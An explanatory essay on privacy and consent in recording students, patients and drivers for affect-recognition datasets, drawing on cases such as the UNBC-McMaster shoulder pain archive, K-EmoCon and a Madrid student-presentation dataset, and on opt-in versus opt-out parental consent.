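# Privacy and consent in recording students, patients and drivers for affect recognition

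## What is recorded for affect recognition, and who is recorded?

Affect recognition is the use of computers to infer a person's emotion, mood, stress, pain or engagement from their face, voice, body or physiological signals such as heart rhythm or sweat on the skin. "Affect" is psychologists' umbrella term for states including emotion and mood, as Katirai (2023) explains in *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*. An emotion tends to pass sooner than a mood and is more likely to be about something. Companies and lawmakers more often say "emotion recognition" or "emotion AI".

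To build an affect recognition system, researchers record people, label each stretch of recording with a state such as "stressed" or "in pain", and train a model to predict these labels for new recordings. Many of the people recorded are students, patients or drivers, who depend on the institution that records them or already live and work under its supervision. This makes privacy and consent harder questions here than in most research with volunteers.

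### One dataset from recruitment to reuse

The UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive is a Canadian collection of face videos. According to *Painful Data*, by Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, researchers recruited 129 people with shoulder pain from three physiotherapy clinics and through advertisements on the McMaster University campus. A quarter of them were students, and over half took medication for the pain.

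Each participant gave informed consent and then took standard tests of how far the arm could move. In some tests, the participant lifted or turned the arm as far as possible. In others, a physiotherapist moved it until it reached its limit or the participant asked to stop. Two cameras filmed the face during tests of both the painful shoulder and the other one, so that each person served as their own comparison.

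The labels came from three sources. After each test participants rated their own pain, partly on a 10-centimetre line that ran from "No pain" to "Pain as bad as could be". Trained observers later watched the videos and scored the pain from 0 to 5. Certified coders then went through the videos frame by frame with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that breaks any expression down into separate muscle movements, and graded the strength of each movement. A formula turns those grades into a pain score for a single frame:

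pain = brow lowering + (cheek raising or eyelid tightening, whichever is stronger) + (nose wrinkling or upper-lip raising, whichever is stronger) + eye closure

Eye closure counts 0 or 1 and everything else 0 to 5, so the score runs from 0 to 16. For example, a frame scores 6 if it shows slight brow lowering (1), strongly raised cheeks and tightened eyelids (4 each, but only one of them counts), and closed eyes (1).

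Observers' scores and participants' own ratings correlated at 0.74, which is high for this kind of measurement but leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. In the 200 videos that the team prepared for release, participants reported no pain in 35 and observers saw none in 92, so in at least 57 videos a trained observer missed pain that the participant reported. The team still used the observers' scores as the target for work on whole videos because it wanted a system that would mimic a human observer, and a model trained on those scores will tend to miss the pain that observers missed.

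Along with the data, the team published results for a baseline model that later systems could be compared against. The model built on the group's earlier work and judged pain in single frames. Software tracked 66 points on each face, and a classifier learned to separate frames with a pain score of 1 or more from frames with a score of 0. The team trained it on all participants but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each participant. It scored 83.9 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure because a program that always answered "no pain" would be right on about 83% of the frames.

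In March 2011 the team gave other researchers access to part of the archive, 200 videos of 25 participants totaling 48,398 frames. Applicants had to sign an agreement and explain how their project would advance the understanding of pain expression or its clinical assessment. They could not share the data or use it commercially. These limits followed from the participants' consent, which covered scientific study of the perception of pain, including pain detection.

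Fourteen years later, researchers were still using the recordings of the same 25 people. *Pain in 3D* (2025) used the 48,398 frames to test a model whose designers had chosen its architecture using computer-generated faces. *LiLAW* (2025) used the videos to test a general technique for training models on unreliable labels, which is further from what the participants agreed to, although the experiment still detects pain. According to *SynPAIN* (2025), the vast majority of face-based pain research relies on publicly available datasets, particularly this one and BioVid. Recordings of a small number of people moving a sore arm have therefore become a standard test in the field. A third dataset, of older adults, is closed to outsiders on ethical grounds.

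### What the sensors measure

Much affect recognition research still relies mainly on faces, but newer datasets combine several signals. In *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations*, Park, Cha and colleagues (2020) had 32 students at KAIST, a South Korean university, debate in pairs for about ten minutes on whether to accept Yemeni refugees. Phones filmed their faces and recorded their voices, while a wristband, a chest sensor and a headset recorded physiological signals. The table covers these signals and gaze, which other studies record with eye trackers.

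| Signal | What the sensor picks up | What researchers hope to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Face video | Movements of the facial muscles and head | Pain, fatigue, emotions such as anger |
| Voice | How a person speaks, and often the words | Depression, distress |
| ECG (electrocardiogram) | Electrical activity of the heart, usually at the chest | Pain, mental workload |
| PPG (photoplethysmography) | The pulse, from blood volume under the skin | Heart rate, and from it workload |
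| EDA (electrodermal activity) | Sweat on the skin | Stress, anxiety, strength of emotion |
| EEG (electroencephalogram) | Electrical activity of the brain, at the scalp | Attention, depression |
| Gaze | Eye movements and pupil size | Attention; autism, together with EEG |

Physiological signals attract researchers because a pulse is harder to fake than a smile. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Computing for Healthcare*, call behavioural data easy to collect but "subjective and deceptive", and physiological data reliable but costly. However, measuring a pulse reliably does not mean identifying an emotion reliably. *Explicit metrics for implicit emotions* gathers studies of learners in which skin conductance reflected stress, anxiety, shame and the general strength of an emotion, so it cannot by itself distinguish between them. In a small pilot experiment, *Physiological Signatures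 of Emotional Processing*, pupil size and the number of eye fixations differed between emotional categories such as fear and happiness, while the average skin response did not.

### Why students, patients and drivers

Supporters of affect recognition in schools want to identify students who are confused or have stopped paying attention before it affects their grades. This hope has some support. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025), though otherwise critical of the technology, cites research in which information about students' emotional states improved achievement and motivation.

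One reason to record patients is that some, such as infants and people with breathing tubes, cannot describe their pain. Lucey and colleagues note that intensive care nurses check for pain about every four hours, and that busy staff elsewhere in the hospital struggle to check even that often. An automatic monitor could check continuously. Liu and colleagues argue that diagnosing depression from self-report is often inaccurate and late. The datasets they survey include interview videos from a study of 962 people that covered depression and anxiety, and recordings of 58 newborns in a neonatal intensive care unit.

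Monitoring drivers is expected to reduce crashes by detecting fatigue or agitation. Katirai describes driving as a notable site of workplace emotion surveillance, with truck drivers as the main example, and adds that the practice is spreading to private cars. Some systems need no camera. Chowdhary and colleagues discuss one that predicts emotion from sound, car speed and other data on the driver's smartphone. Its designers present it as unobtrusive, which also makes it easy for a driver not to notice.

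Students, patients and professional drivers each depend on an institution that has a routine reason to monitor them. A university grades its students and tracks their attendance, a clinic treats its patients and checks their vital signs, and a haulage firm pays its drivers and logs their hours at the wheel. A request to take part in a study may therefore come, or seem to come, from the body that decides on the grade, the treatment or the job. The shoulder pain researchers recruited in clinics, and the KAIST team recruited through an online student board at its own university, though neither fact shows that anyone felt pressured. Private motorists fit this pattern less well because no employer is involved, but the maker of the car may still control what its sensors collect.

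### Recordings, inferences and the terms for them

Any affect recognition study produces recordings and emotion inferences, which need separate protection. A recording is the video, the sound file or the trace of the pulse. An emotion inference is the system's output about the person, such as "stressed" or a pain score of 6. Researchers have mostly worried about the recordings. Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that propose technical fixes for privacy problems in emotion AI, and found that 39 described the input data as sensitive, while very few described the inferences that way. Yet an inference can do harm even after the recording is gone, as when a school deletes the video of a lesson but keeps the note that a pupil was bored in it. Labels given by people raise the same concern. The K-EmoCon files, for example, include the debating partner's judgement of each student's emotions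 for every five seconds of debate, chosen from a list that includes boredom and contempt.

Personal data are any information about an identifiable person. Data are pseudonymised when researchers have replaced names with codes but someone with further information could still identify the people. In K-EmoCon, for example, participants appear as P1 to P32, but the published description gives the age and gender for each code, so a fellow student who knew who had taken part might match some of them. Data are anonymous only if no one could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. A face video can hardly meet that standard, and recordings can also reveal things unrelated to emotion. Biometric data result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural traits, though EU data protection law and the EU AI Act define the term differently.

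Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and sharing no more personal data than the stated purpose needs. If a study needs only heart rate, filming faces as well goes against this principle. An ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the US) reviews research on people before it starts. KAIST's board approved the K-EmoCon study and its consent form, which had one question about taking part and another about releasing footage with faces and voices. Eleven of the 32 students refused the release, and the team left their videos out. The team's inventory of the dataset still lists sound recordings of all 16 debates, including those in which the eleven spoke.

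### Can a machine read emotion from a body?

Affect recognition assumes that people show their inner states regularly enough for a machine to detect them. For faces, this assumption owes most to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that a few basic emotions each have an expression shared by people everywhere. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors published the best-known challenge to this view. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the summary in Psychological Science in the Public Interest, lists their four conditions. For a scowl to indicate anger, people must scowl whenever they are angry (reliability) and rarely scowl otherwise (specificity). The pattern must hold across studies and populations (generalizability), and researchers must show that the scowling person really is angry (validity). The evidence fell short on all four. A smile, for instance, can signal submission,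 and Trobriand Islanders took the supposed fear expression as a sign that someone meant to attack.

Researchers still disagree about how closely facial expressions match feelings. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, filmed 163 people as they recounted moments of 22 positive emotions. Nine of the emotions were each associated with a distinct facial pattern, eight shared a pattern with one other emotion, and five had none. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people across cultures produce largely the same expressions, with some variation. By contrast, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, accept that smiles accompany happiness more often than chance would predict but call the link between feelings and faces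 "weak and variable". Lee, Hwang and Kim (2026), in *From seeing to showing*, call the question "highly contested".

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The young Dutch speakers in Manokara and colleagues' study chose the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly. A teacher cannot tell what one pupil feels on an ordinary day from a pattern that appears across a group at its most expressive moments. Pain may be easier to see than most emotions, as the 0.74 correlation in the shoulder videos suggests, but not in every patient. *ReMiX-MAE* (2026), a study of people with a chronic pain condition, found that many video frames looked close to neutral even when the patient reported meaningful pain.

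Better labels would not solve every problem, because it is unclear what makes a label correct. Park and colleagues at KAIST doubt that emotions have a "ground truth" at all. People hide what they feel, do not notice it, or cannot put it into words, so the team collected ratings from the student, the debating partner and five outside raters, and did not treat any of them as correct.

Answering the scientific criticism would also make data minimisation harder, because researchers would have to record more of real people's lives. Barrett and her co-authors want future studies to follow people through everyday life and to measure posture, gait, tone of voice and bodily changes as well as the face. Dawel and colleagues want studies to use spontaneous expressions instead of posed ones. Katirai relays a warning that adding more kinds of contextual data could spread intensive surveillance of emotions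 through cities.

### Harm from wrong inferences and from right ones

If a monitor interprets a neutral face as the absence of pain, the patient may go without medication. A student whom software wrongly marks as disengaged may get a worse report, and a driver it wrongly marks as agitated may lose shifts. These errors may affect some groups more than others. Chowdhary and colleagues cite studies that found emotion AI biased by gender, race, age and disability. The errors can also be hard to contest, because a machine's score looks objective and the person has only their own account to dispute it.

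Accuracy would remove these harms but not others. People conceal feelings for good reasons, as when an employee smiles to hide anger at a boss. A system that detected the anger would take away the employee's choice about what the boss knows. Chowdhary and colleagues also report the argument that even an accurate and unbiased system threatens people's dignity, because whoever holds the inferences can use them to manipulate decisions. Drivers are the hardest case, since other people on the road benefit from a correct warning that someone is exhausted. The harm to drivers depends largely on who receives the inference. A warning light that only the driver sees does little harm, but the driver could lose the job if the same warning went into an employer's file.

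## When does a participant's agreement count as consent?

Researchers and ethics committees generally treat a participant's agreement as consent only if the person received the relevant information, understood it, was free to refuse, agreed to a specific purpose and can withdraw later. Data protection law separately determines whether this consent also permits researchers to process the data. Participants may not distinguish the two. O'Dea, Naz and colleagues (2026) call this confusion the "consent misconception" in *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping*.

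### Five conditions, tested on real datasets

Informing people fully is difficult in emotion research because knowing an experiment's aim can change how they respond to it. In *Translating Emotions to Annotations*, Singh, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) fitted 37 volunteers at an institute in Delhi with pulse and sweat sensors and showed them eight short virtual reality videos, such as a roller coaster ride or the aftermath of an earthquake. The team briefed the volunteers without revealing the study's objectives, and the volunteers then read about the risks and signed a consent form. Withholding the objectives is defensible if knowing them would not have changed anyone's decision to join.

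A questionnaire that the team sent out the day before is harder to defend. It asked about psychological distress, and the team treated volunteering for the study as "implicit consent" to answering it. The team therefore collected mental health information before anyone had signed a consent form, and 17 of the 37 had scores that suggested high distress.

People can also receive all the information and not understand it. For *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025), researchers summarised the consent form in a short video and later emailed participants a copy showing their choices. These steps help but do not test whether participants understood the form. The mPower study, which O'Dea and colleagues cite as a good example, built comprehension checks into its digital consent process.

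How freely people can refuse depends partly on who is asking, since it can be hard to turn down a teacher, clinician or employer. It also depends on what they would lose by refusing. The students in *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) could choose which sensors to wear and whether to be filmed, so they could refuse the camera and stay in the study.

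When participants consent to a specific use of their recordings, that limits what researchers may do with them afterwards. The heart patients in *M3PD Dataset* (2025), a collection of face and fingertip videos, agreed to non-commercial academic research under access control, so the team plans to release the videos only on request. For *A 1000-hour EEG-EMG-audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (2026), three men consented separately to recording and to long-term sharing. They agreed to sharing on condition that the shared data would not identify them, so the researchers masked the voices.

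Participants can withdraw most easily before anyone outside the research team has the data. Participants in *The CASTLE 2024 Dataset* (2025), a recording of daily life in a shared house, could switch off the cameras at any time. Before the public release, they could also review the footage from their own camera and have segments removed.

### Specific, broad and tiered consent

Most disagreement about consent for datasets concerns the requirement to name a specific purpose, because a dataset is useful partly for studies that nobody has planned yet. The table lists the main options, with an invented example of each for a face video.

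| Type of consent | What the participant agrees to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study with a stated aim | Testing whether software can detect pain after shoulder surgery |
| Broad | A range of future research, within stated limits | Any non-commercial research on emotion that an ethics committee approves |
| Tiered | Separate choices for each use | Yes to analysis by other universities, no to showing the face in publications |
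| Dynamic | Choices that the participant can revise online | Yes at first, then no when a company applies for access |

Broad consent, unlike blanket consent, sets limits. According to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, typical limits include a ban on commercial use and review by an ethics committee. In 2018 the United States revised the Common Rule, its regulation for federally supported research on people, to permit broad consent for later research on identifiable data. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, a review of guidelines for biobanks (collections of tissue samples and health data), describes broad consent as the internationally endorsed default.

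The case for asking participants once for consent to future studies is that it makes reuse and replication easier. A model that detects distress in one group of volunteers may fail on another, and other teams need recordings to check this. O'Dea and colleagues argue that clinical use will require testing on larger and more diverse samples, while suitable public datasets are scarce. If researchers had to ask everyone again for each new study, they would lose the recordings of anyone they could no longer reach. Reuse also spares people discomfort, since a study that uses the shoulder pain videos doesn't need new participants to move their sore arms.

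The case against broad consent is that no one can foresee how the data will later be used. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* gives the example of a patient who agrees to diabetes research and whose data then help to train algorithms for unrelated conditions or commercial products. This has happened at scale with UK Biobank, which drew controversy in 2024 and 2025 because its data had reached research connected to insurance and embryo screening, although donors had heard mainly about treating disease. Broad consent can also last up to 30 years in Europe, long enough for laws and a person's own values to change. Emotion research is an unusually broad category. A student might gladly help a study of how people misread each other in conversation but object to software that ranks pupils by attentiveness, yet a researcher could honestly describe both as research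 on emotion.

Whether agreement to future uses counts as consent depends largely on whether anyone checks each new use. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* notes that under broad consent, an ethics committee usually reviews every new project to see whether it falls within what participants agreed to. This can work for a biobank that controls access to its samples, but not for face videos that anyone can download, because the committee never hears of the new projects. Broad consent therefore gives people in such a dataset little more protection than blanket consent, whatever limits the form describes.

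Many scholars want to give participants more continuous control. *Data altruism and the "consent" question*, a literature review, counted 15 references in favour of dynamic consent and 6 in favour of meta consent, in which people choose a different type of consent for each kind of research. But dynamic consent remains mostly at the pilot stage, and repeated requests tire people out. The CHRIS biobank let participants revise their choices online, and few did, though participants valued the option. O'Dea and colleagues propose a compromise in which participants give broad consent at enrolment and choose again only when the processing changes, for example when researchers want to train a new AI model. This seems sensible for large databanks with permanent staff. Researchers running a small affect study are unlikely to maintain a consent platform for decades, but they can ask participants one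 or two more questions on the day of recording.

### What one extra question achieved in K-EmoCon

The K-EmoCon form asked about release separately, so students could take part in the debates and keep their footage private "without any disadvantage", according to Park and colleagues. Of the 32 students, 21 agreed to the release and 11 did not.

Eleven participants refused to have their video released, which reduced the released video from a possible 346 minutes (173 minutes of two-person debate, counted once for each person) to 223. The team could still share those participants' physiological signals and emotion ratings, apart from a few files lost to faulty sensors.

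An all-or-nothing form would have lost far more data. If the eleven who refused the release had gone home, the study would have lost a third of its participants, and some of those who agreed would have lost their debate partners. This would have affected 6 to 11 of the 16 debates, depending on how many refusers were paired with each other, and left only 5 to 10 intact. The team could have recruited replacements, but only from people who did not mind the release.

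Some of the eleven might have signed against their wishes. They saw the form only on arrival, after agreeing to a date and receiving four articles to read, and they expected to be paid. If all of them had signed, the dataset would have looked complete, with no sign that a third of the students would have refused if they had felt able to.

Losing refusers also biases a sample if they differ from everyone else. The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

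error in the released average = share who refused × (average of those who agreed − average of those who refused)

K-EmoCon participants rated their nervousness from 1 to 4. Suppose, for illustration, that students who agreed to release their videos averaged 2 and those who refused averaged 3. Refusers make up 34% of the sample, so the true average would be 2.34, and the released videos would understate it by 0.34. The videos would contain too few nervous faces, and a model trained on them would probably do worst on people who dislike being filmed.

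Separate consent does not remove this bias from the videos, but it makes the bias measurable. The dataset contains self-ratings from all 32 students and a file listing which recordings exist for each of them, so a researcher with access could compare the two groups, which would be impossible under an all-or-nothing form. Park and colleagues do not report this comparison. With groups of 21 and 11, it would reliably detect only large differences, of about one standard deviation or more.

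The inventory still lists sound files for every debate, which is a weak point. Deleting the files in which the eleven spoke would also have removed the voices of partners who had agreed. When two people are recorded together, one person's consent cannot determine what happens to the other's data, so the form should explain what the team will do when partners disagree.

### What 100 students understood about sharing their data

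Separate choices help only if people understand them. Lee, Kang and Lee (*Understanding Privacy Risks and Perceived Benefits in Open Dataset Collection*, 2022) studied this at KAIST while building an open dataset for affect recognition. For four weeks, a phone app, a wristband and a heart rate sensor logged 31 types of data from 100 students, most from one research university. The app recorded location, app use, typing rhythm and the times of calls and texts, but not their content. It also asked about mood, stress and attention at least ten times a day. Participants received about $85.

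The researchers explained at an orientation that they would release the data publicly after removing identifying details, and they handed out a description of every data stream. Given the choice to exclude certain types of data, 85 students released everything and 15 excluded something, most often location, app use or app notifications. The team surveyed everyone before and after the four weeks and interviewed 26 students, including all 15 who had excluded data.

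Money was the main reason for joining. Students rated it 5.67 as a motive on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.32 for contributing to science. Interviewees also mentioned curiosity about their own habits and the chance to wear a smartwatch. Some of the Delhi volunteers were similarly excited mainly by the headset. Three of the 15 said they would switch to complete release for about $8 more. One who declined called the researchers "cheapskates" and said he would reconsider for a higher offer.

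Students worried more about being judged than about hackers. One withheld his call and text logs because they were nearly empty and readers might take him for a loner. Another withheld his location after imagining a stranger noticing that he visited the same address every week and looking up his heart rate during the visits. The only student to withhold heart rate had symptoms of depression and feared that someone close to him would recognise him if the data circulated within the university.

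On average, students felt least comfortable releasing text and call logs (3.3 on a scale where 7 was most comfortable) and fairly comfortable releasing heart rate (4.8). Interviewees found it hard to see how step counts or sleep related to emotion. They seem to have judged each type of data by how private it looked, and so worried least about some of the signals used to infer emotion. Students' ratings barely changed over the four weeks. Lee and colleagues think this is because students poorly understood what the data could be used for, and several interviewees could no longer remember what the phone had collected. One complained that the handout listed the data types without explaining why an emotion study needed them.

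Lee and colleagues also suggest that participants showed a "control paradox", in which people share more when they feel in control. One student had assumed that accepting the money meant giving up any right to the data, and was so relieved to be offered a choice that they released everything. Tiered consent may therefore lead people to share more than they otherwise would, but the evidence is thin. The study had no comparison group without a choice, and the team interviewed only 11 of the 85 participants who chose complete release.

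The 85% figure probably overstates how willing people are in general, because the sample included only people who had already signed up for a project that would publish their data. No one withdrew during the study, but participants could not change their release settings once it had begun, so a student who regretted sharing one data type had to keep sharing it or retract consent. Refusal also depends on what people are asked to release. In *MMME* (2025), an emotion dataset, 13 of 75 participants did not allow publication of their face images, but the form gave them no way to stop their recordings from being shared for research.

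### Consenting to reveal what you do not know about yourself

Unlike someone answering a questionnaire, a person wearing sensors may not know what they have disclosed. In the theoretical paper *Utilizing the Walla Emotion Model to Standardize Terminological Clarity*, Walla (2026) asks how anyone can consent to revealing a state they are unaware of. Walla's example comes from a laboratory method that measures how hard people blink at a sudden loud noise, because people blink harder when they are in a negative state. Depressed people said they liked pleasant pictures, but their blinks indicated a more negative response than those of healthy people.

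In the Delhi experiment, however, participants' own ratings changed with the type of video, but their average skin conductance and a standard measure of heart rate variability did not change significantly. Singh and colleagues conclude that people were reporting their interpretation of an experience more than their bodily reaction to it. Walla, who regards verbal reports as distorted, would see such a gap as a reason to trust the body more. But these two measures may have been too crude to reveal much about emotion, in which case participants disclosed less than they might fear.

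Skin conductance differed between volunteers who scored high and low on neuroticism, a personality trait linked to anxiety and low mood. The team ran many tests on small groups, so this could easily be chance. If the difference is real, volunteers who agreed to a study of their reactions to videos also revealed something about their personality.

People can consent to a recording without knowing what it will reveal about them. They consent to blood tests because they do not know what is in their blood, and the consent is sound if they know what kinds of condition the test can find and who will see the result. For affect recognition, the equivalent would be telling participants which emotion inferences the team intends to draw and which it will not attempt. Walla similarly recommends that researchers collect only the signals a task needs and leave unrelated information alone even when they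 could extract it.

Consent is harder to obtain for inferences that become possible only later. Nogel (2026), in *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI*, points out that researchers can reanalyse stored genetic data as models improve and draw conclusions that become medically relevant long after someone gave the sample. The same is true of stored recordings of faces and heartbeats. A list of intended inferences covers what is possible today, so it protects participants later only if the data use agreement also binds new users to it.

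### A franker form

Some recent consent forms state more of this uncertainty. *CoMind* (Gavryushin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 125 people cooking in pairs to study how they infer each other's intentions. It is not an emotion dataset, but it raises the same difficulty. The team left faces unblurred because gaze and expression were among the signals it wanted to study.

Participants who sign the form confirm that they have been told about possible misuse, including that a stranger could run face recognition on the videos and match them to data on public platforms. The form also states that the purpose and scope of later uses are "not foreseeable". *SIGMA-ASL* (2026), a sign language dataset, similarly warns that public release carries a risk of misuse "beyond our control".

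The CoMind form's account of what releasing the video could lead to is more useful than a general assurance of confidentiality, because participants can relate it to their own lives. Someone with hundreds of tagged photographs online can see that the risk is greater for them than for someone with none. But the form also promises that publications will not reveal who participants are and that pseudonymisation will protect their identity, which is hard to reconcile with a recognisable face. One signature also covers both taking part and the release of the video. A good form would combine CoMind's clearer account of the consequences with the real choice about release that the K-EmoCon procedure gave students.

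### Withdrawal after release

The CoMind form allows participants to revoke their consent at any time without giving a reason, and to request deletion of their data. If the team has not yet released the data, it can delete the files. If it has shared them under controlled access, it can ask each recipient to delete their copies, though it can rarely check that they have. If the files were publicly downloadable, the team does not know whom to ask.

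Removing a participant's influence from a trained model is harder still. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little in response to every recording, so no separate part of the finished model comes from one participant. The straightforward solution is to retrain the model without that person's data. The original team might manage this for a small model, but it cannot make every other group do the same. O'Dea and colleagues suggest letting participants withdraw their data from future training, leaving existing models unchanged, and recording which data each model used. This is realistic, provided that participants learn about the limit before they sign.

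Researchers also have their own reasons to resist deletion. The team behind the student presentation dataset will review each withdrawal request with a view to "maintaining the coherence and consistency of the dataset". This concern is legitimate, because if one of the 25 people in the shared shoulder pain videos withdrew, new results would no longer be strictly comparable with those published since 2011. But a request that researchers weigh against their own convenience is weaker than a right to withdraw, and participants should know which one they have.

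For most participants, a stray copy of their video matters more than a model already trained on it. The video shows their face and may reveal their distress to anyone who opens it, whereas a pain detector trained on it will usually reveal little about them. Having the model retrained without their data matters more to people who object to its purpose, such as a student whose recording helped to build a classroom monitoring system. Since neither copies nor models can be reliably recalled, the best safeguard is to give participants time before release. A team could wait a few weeks after recording, let participants watch their own footage, as those in CASTLE did, and then ask again whether they agree to its release.

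## Can students freely refuse to be recorded?

Students can refuse freely only if refusing doesn't disadvantage them, and that is hard to arrange in a classroom. The teacher grades the students and may also run the study. Classmates notice who isn't wearing a sensor. A camera at the front of a lecture hall films everyone in view, so a student who refuses must sit somewhere else, stay away, or trust the researchers to remove their image afterwards.

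Researchers usually promise that refusing will not affect grades. Students may doubt this even when the teacher keeps the promise, because they cannot see what went into a grade. In questionnaire studies, someone outside the course can collect the forms, so that the teacher learns who agreed only after the grades are final. This does not work with cameras and wristbands, because the teacher can see who agreed by looking around the room.

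### What students refused in Madrid

*A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* describes SOPHIAS, a useful test of whether students can freely refuse to be recorded, because they could refuse each device separately. The dataset covers 65 students at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid who were recorded giving talks for their courses in spring 2025. The 46 undergraduates spoke alone, and the 19 master's students spoke in four groups.

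One webcam filmed the speaker, and another filmed the classmates who were scoring the talk alongside the teacher. Speakers and scorers could wear a smartwatch that measured heart rate. An observer wore eye-tracking glasses, which also filmed whatever the observer was facing. A research assistant labelled the speaker's behaviour as it happened, using terms such as "stressed", "confident" and "nervous movement", and an annotator later refined the labels from the video.

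The team explained the sensors in a preparatory class and handed out the consent form at the end. It assured students that their grades would not be affected if they refused or took part only partially. The published files show what the 46 solo speakers decided.

| Device | Speakers who refused | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch | 21 | 46% |
| Fixed camera | 8 | 17% |
| Observer's eye-tracking glasses | 7 | 15% |

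From these numbers, many students seem to have believed the promise about grades. Nearly half refused the watch, although the KAIST students had been fairly comfortable releasing their heart rates. A pulse may feel more private during a talk that a teacher is marking, since it could reveal nerves that the speaker has hidden. Some students may have found the watch a nuisance.

Separate choices can also combine in ways that students may not have intended. Two speakers refused the fixed camera but accepted the glasses, whose front camera also pointed at them. The team ran face detection on 37 recordings from the glasses, which is consistent with leaving those two out, but the speakers may not have realised that the glasses could film. At least six of the eight who refused the fixed camera still have their voices in the dataset, presumably because they agreed to audio recording.

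Refusals were also not confidential. The teacher could see them in class, and the team later published the code of every session in which a speaker refused the camera or the glasses. The codes appear to begin with the date, so a classmate who remembers the timetable could work out who refused. Publishing only the number of refusals would have prevented this.

The team left faces unblurred because it wanted researchers to study expression, gaze and head position. It replaced students' identifiers with random codes and used software to silence their names in the audio, but it does not describe the dataset as anonymous. The files also include the teacher's scores, classmates' written comments, and each speaker's age and gender, and only six of the 46 undergraduates were women.

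Anyone who wants the data must sign an agreement not to redistribute it or try to identify the people in it, which keeps the videos off the open web. But the team grants access to any applicant who accepts these terms, including companies doing research and development, so the protection depends mostly on whether recipients follow them.

Students could choose which sensors to accept, so they did not have to agree to every recording or drop out, but this left the data less complete. Only 5 of the 50 sessions have every expected file, partly because of technical faults. Refusing the camera may also have put students at a disadvantage, since speakers watched the video of their own talk before assessing themselves, and those who refused presumably had no video to watch. It would be fairer to let students be filmed for their own use and delete the video afterwards.

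### When the student is a child

Children usually cannot give legal consent, so researchers seek permission from a parent and assent from the child. In the US, the Common Rule defines assent as a child's affirmative agreement, so failure to object does not count. Assent matters because the child is the one being recorded, and parents do not always ask their children before agreeing. Van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2023), in *Parents’ perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research*, cite evidence from healthcare that 12- to 14-year-olds can decide as competently as adults.

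Schools and researchers ask for parental permission in two ways. Under opt-in, a child takes part only if a parent agrees, for example by returning a signed form. Under opt-out, the child takes part unless a parent objects. The choice greatly affects who takes part in a study.

*Active (Opt-In) Consent Underestimates Mean BMI-z and the Prevalence of Overweight* compares two rounds of an Australian study of children's weight, in which 36% of pupils took part under opt-in consent and 84% under opt-out consent. The review *Methods, strategies, and incentives to increase response to mental health surveys* includes a trial that randomly assigned schools to opt-in or opt-out consent. The response rates were 29% and 79%, respectively, though the reviewers judged the trial to have a high risk of bias.

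The clearest evidence comes from outside schools. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a review of research on health records, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to opt-in or opt-out consent for linking data on their children's vaccinations and hospital visits. Under opt-in, 21% agreed, compared with 95.6% under opt-out. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the default determined the outcome for about three in four mothers.

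Most parents who do not reply probably have no objection. Van Woudenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which parents who had not returned the form were about ten times more likely to agree than to refuse. Opt-in consent therefore excludes many children whose parents would not have minded. Opt-out consent may instead include children whose parents would have objected, because researchers do not know whether a parent who stays silent received and understood the letter.

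### Who goes missing under opt-in

Opt-in consent matters more when the children it leaves out differ from the rest. They did in the Australian study, where opt-in consent understated the share of girls who were overweight or obese by 8.5 percentage points.

In *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, Koning and van der Rijst (2026) report on a Dutch alcohol survey that 691 pupils aged 12 to 17 had joined under opt-out parental consent. When the survey switched to opt-in a year later, 352 of them (51%) still had consent. The pupils who dropped out were older, more often girls, and more likely to have parents with relaxed rules about drinking. Some of the age difference arose because pupils aged 16 and over could decide for themselves, and the researchers could not distinguish these pupils' refusals from parents' refusals.

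Earlier studies mostly found that boys, ethnic minorities and pupils with lower grades were underrepresented under opt-in consent. They also found that the missing pupils tended to be more impulsive and to report fewer positive relationships with peers. The losses vary from study to study, so researchers cannot fix them with a standard correction. A classroom dataset for affect recognition may therefore contain too few of the pupils whose distress a school would most want to notice.

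A camera adds a problem that questionnaires do not have. A pupil without permission can read a book while the others fill in a form, but in a filmed lesson that pupil is still in the room. Suppose, for simplicity, that parents decide independently of each other. The chance that a class of n pupils contains no one without permission is

chance = (share of parents who agree)ⁿ

If 95% of pupils agree under opt-out, the chance that everyone in a class of 25 agrees is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so nearly three classes in four would include at least one pupil whom the researchers may not film. With the Dutch opt-in rate of 51%, about 12 of the 25 would lack permission, and almost no class would have permission for everyone. Researchers must then seat these pupils out of view, blur them or move them to another room, any of which can single a child out. Seating them out of view is usually the least bad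 option, as long as they can still take a full part in the lesson.

Van Woudenberg and colleagues asked 156 Dutch parents to rate how appropriate opt-in and opt-out consent were, on a scale from 1 to 7. For classroom observation, parents rated opt-out at 5.06 and opt-in at 4.74, which the researchers treat as equivalent. Opt-out scored only 3.57 when children would take photos or make videos. Parents were also reluctant to have even anonymised data placed in an open repository. Their average openness to this was 3.16, compared with 4.34 for sharing with other researchers. These parents belonged to an online survey panel, so they may be more relaxed about research than most parents.

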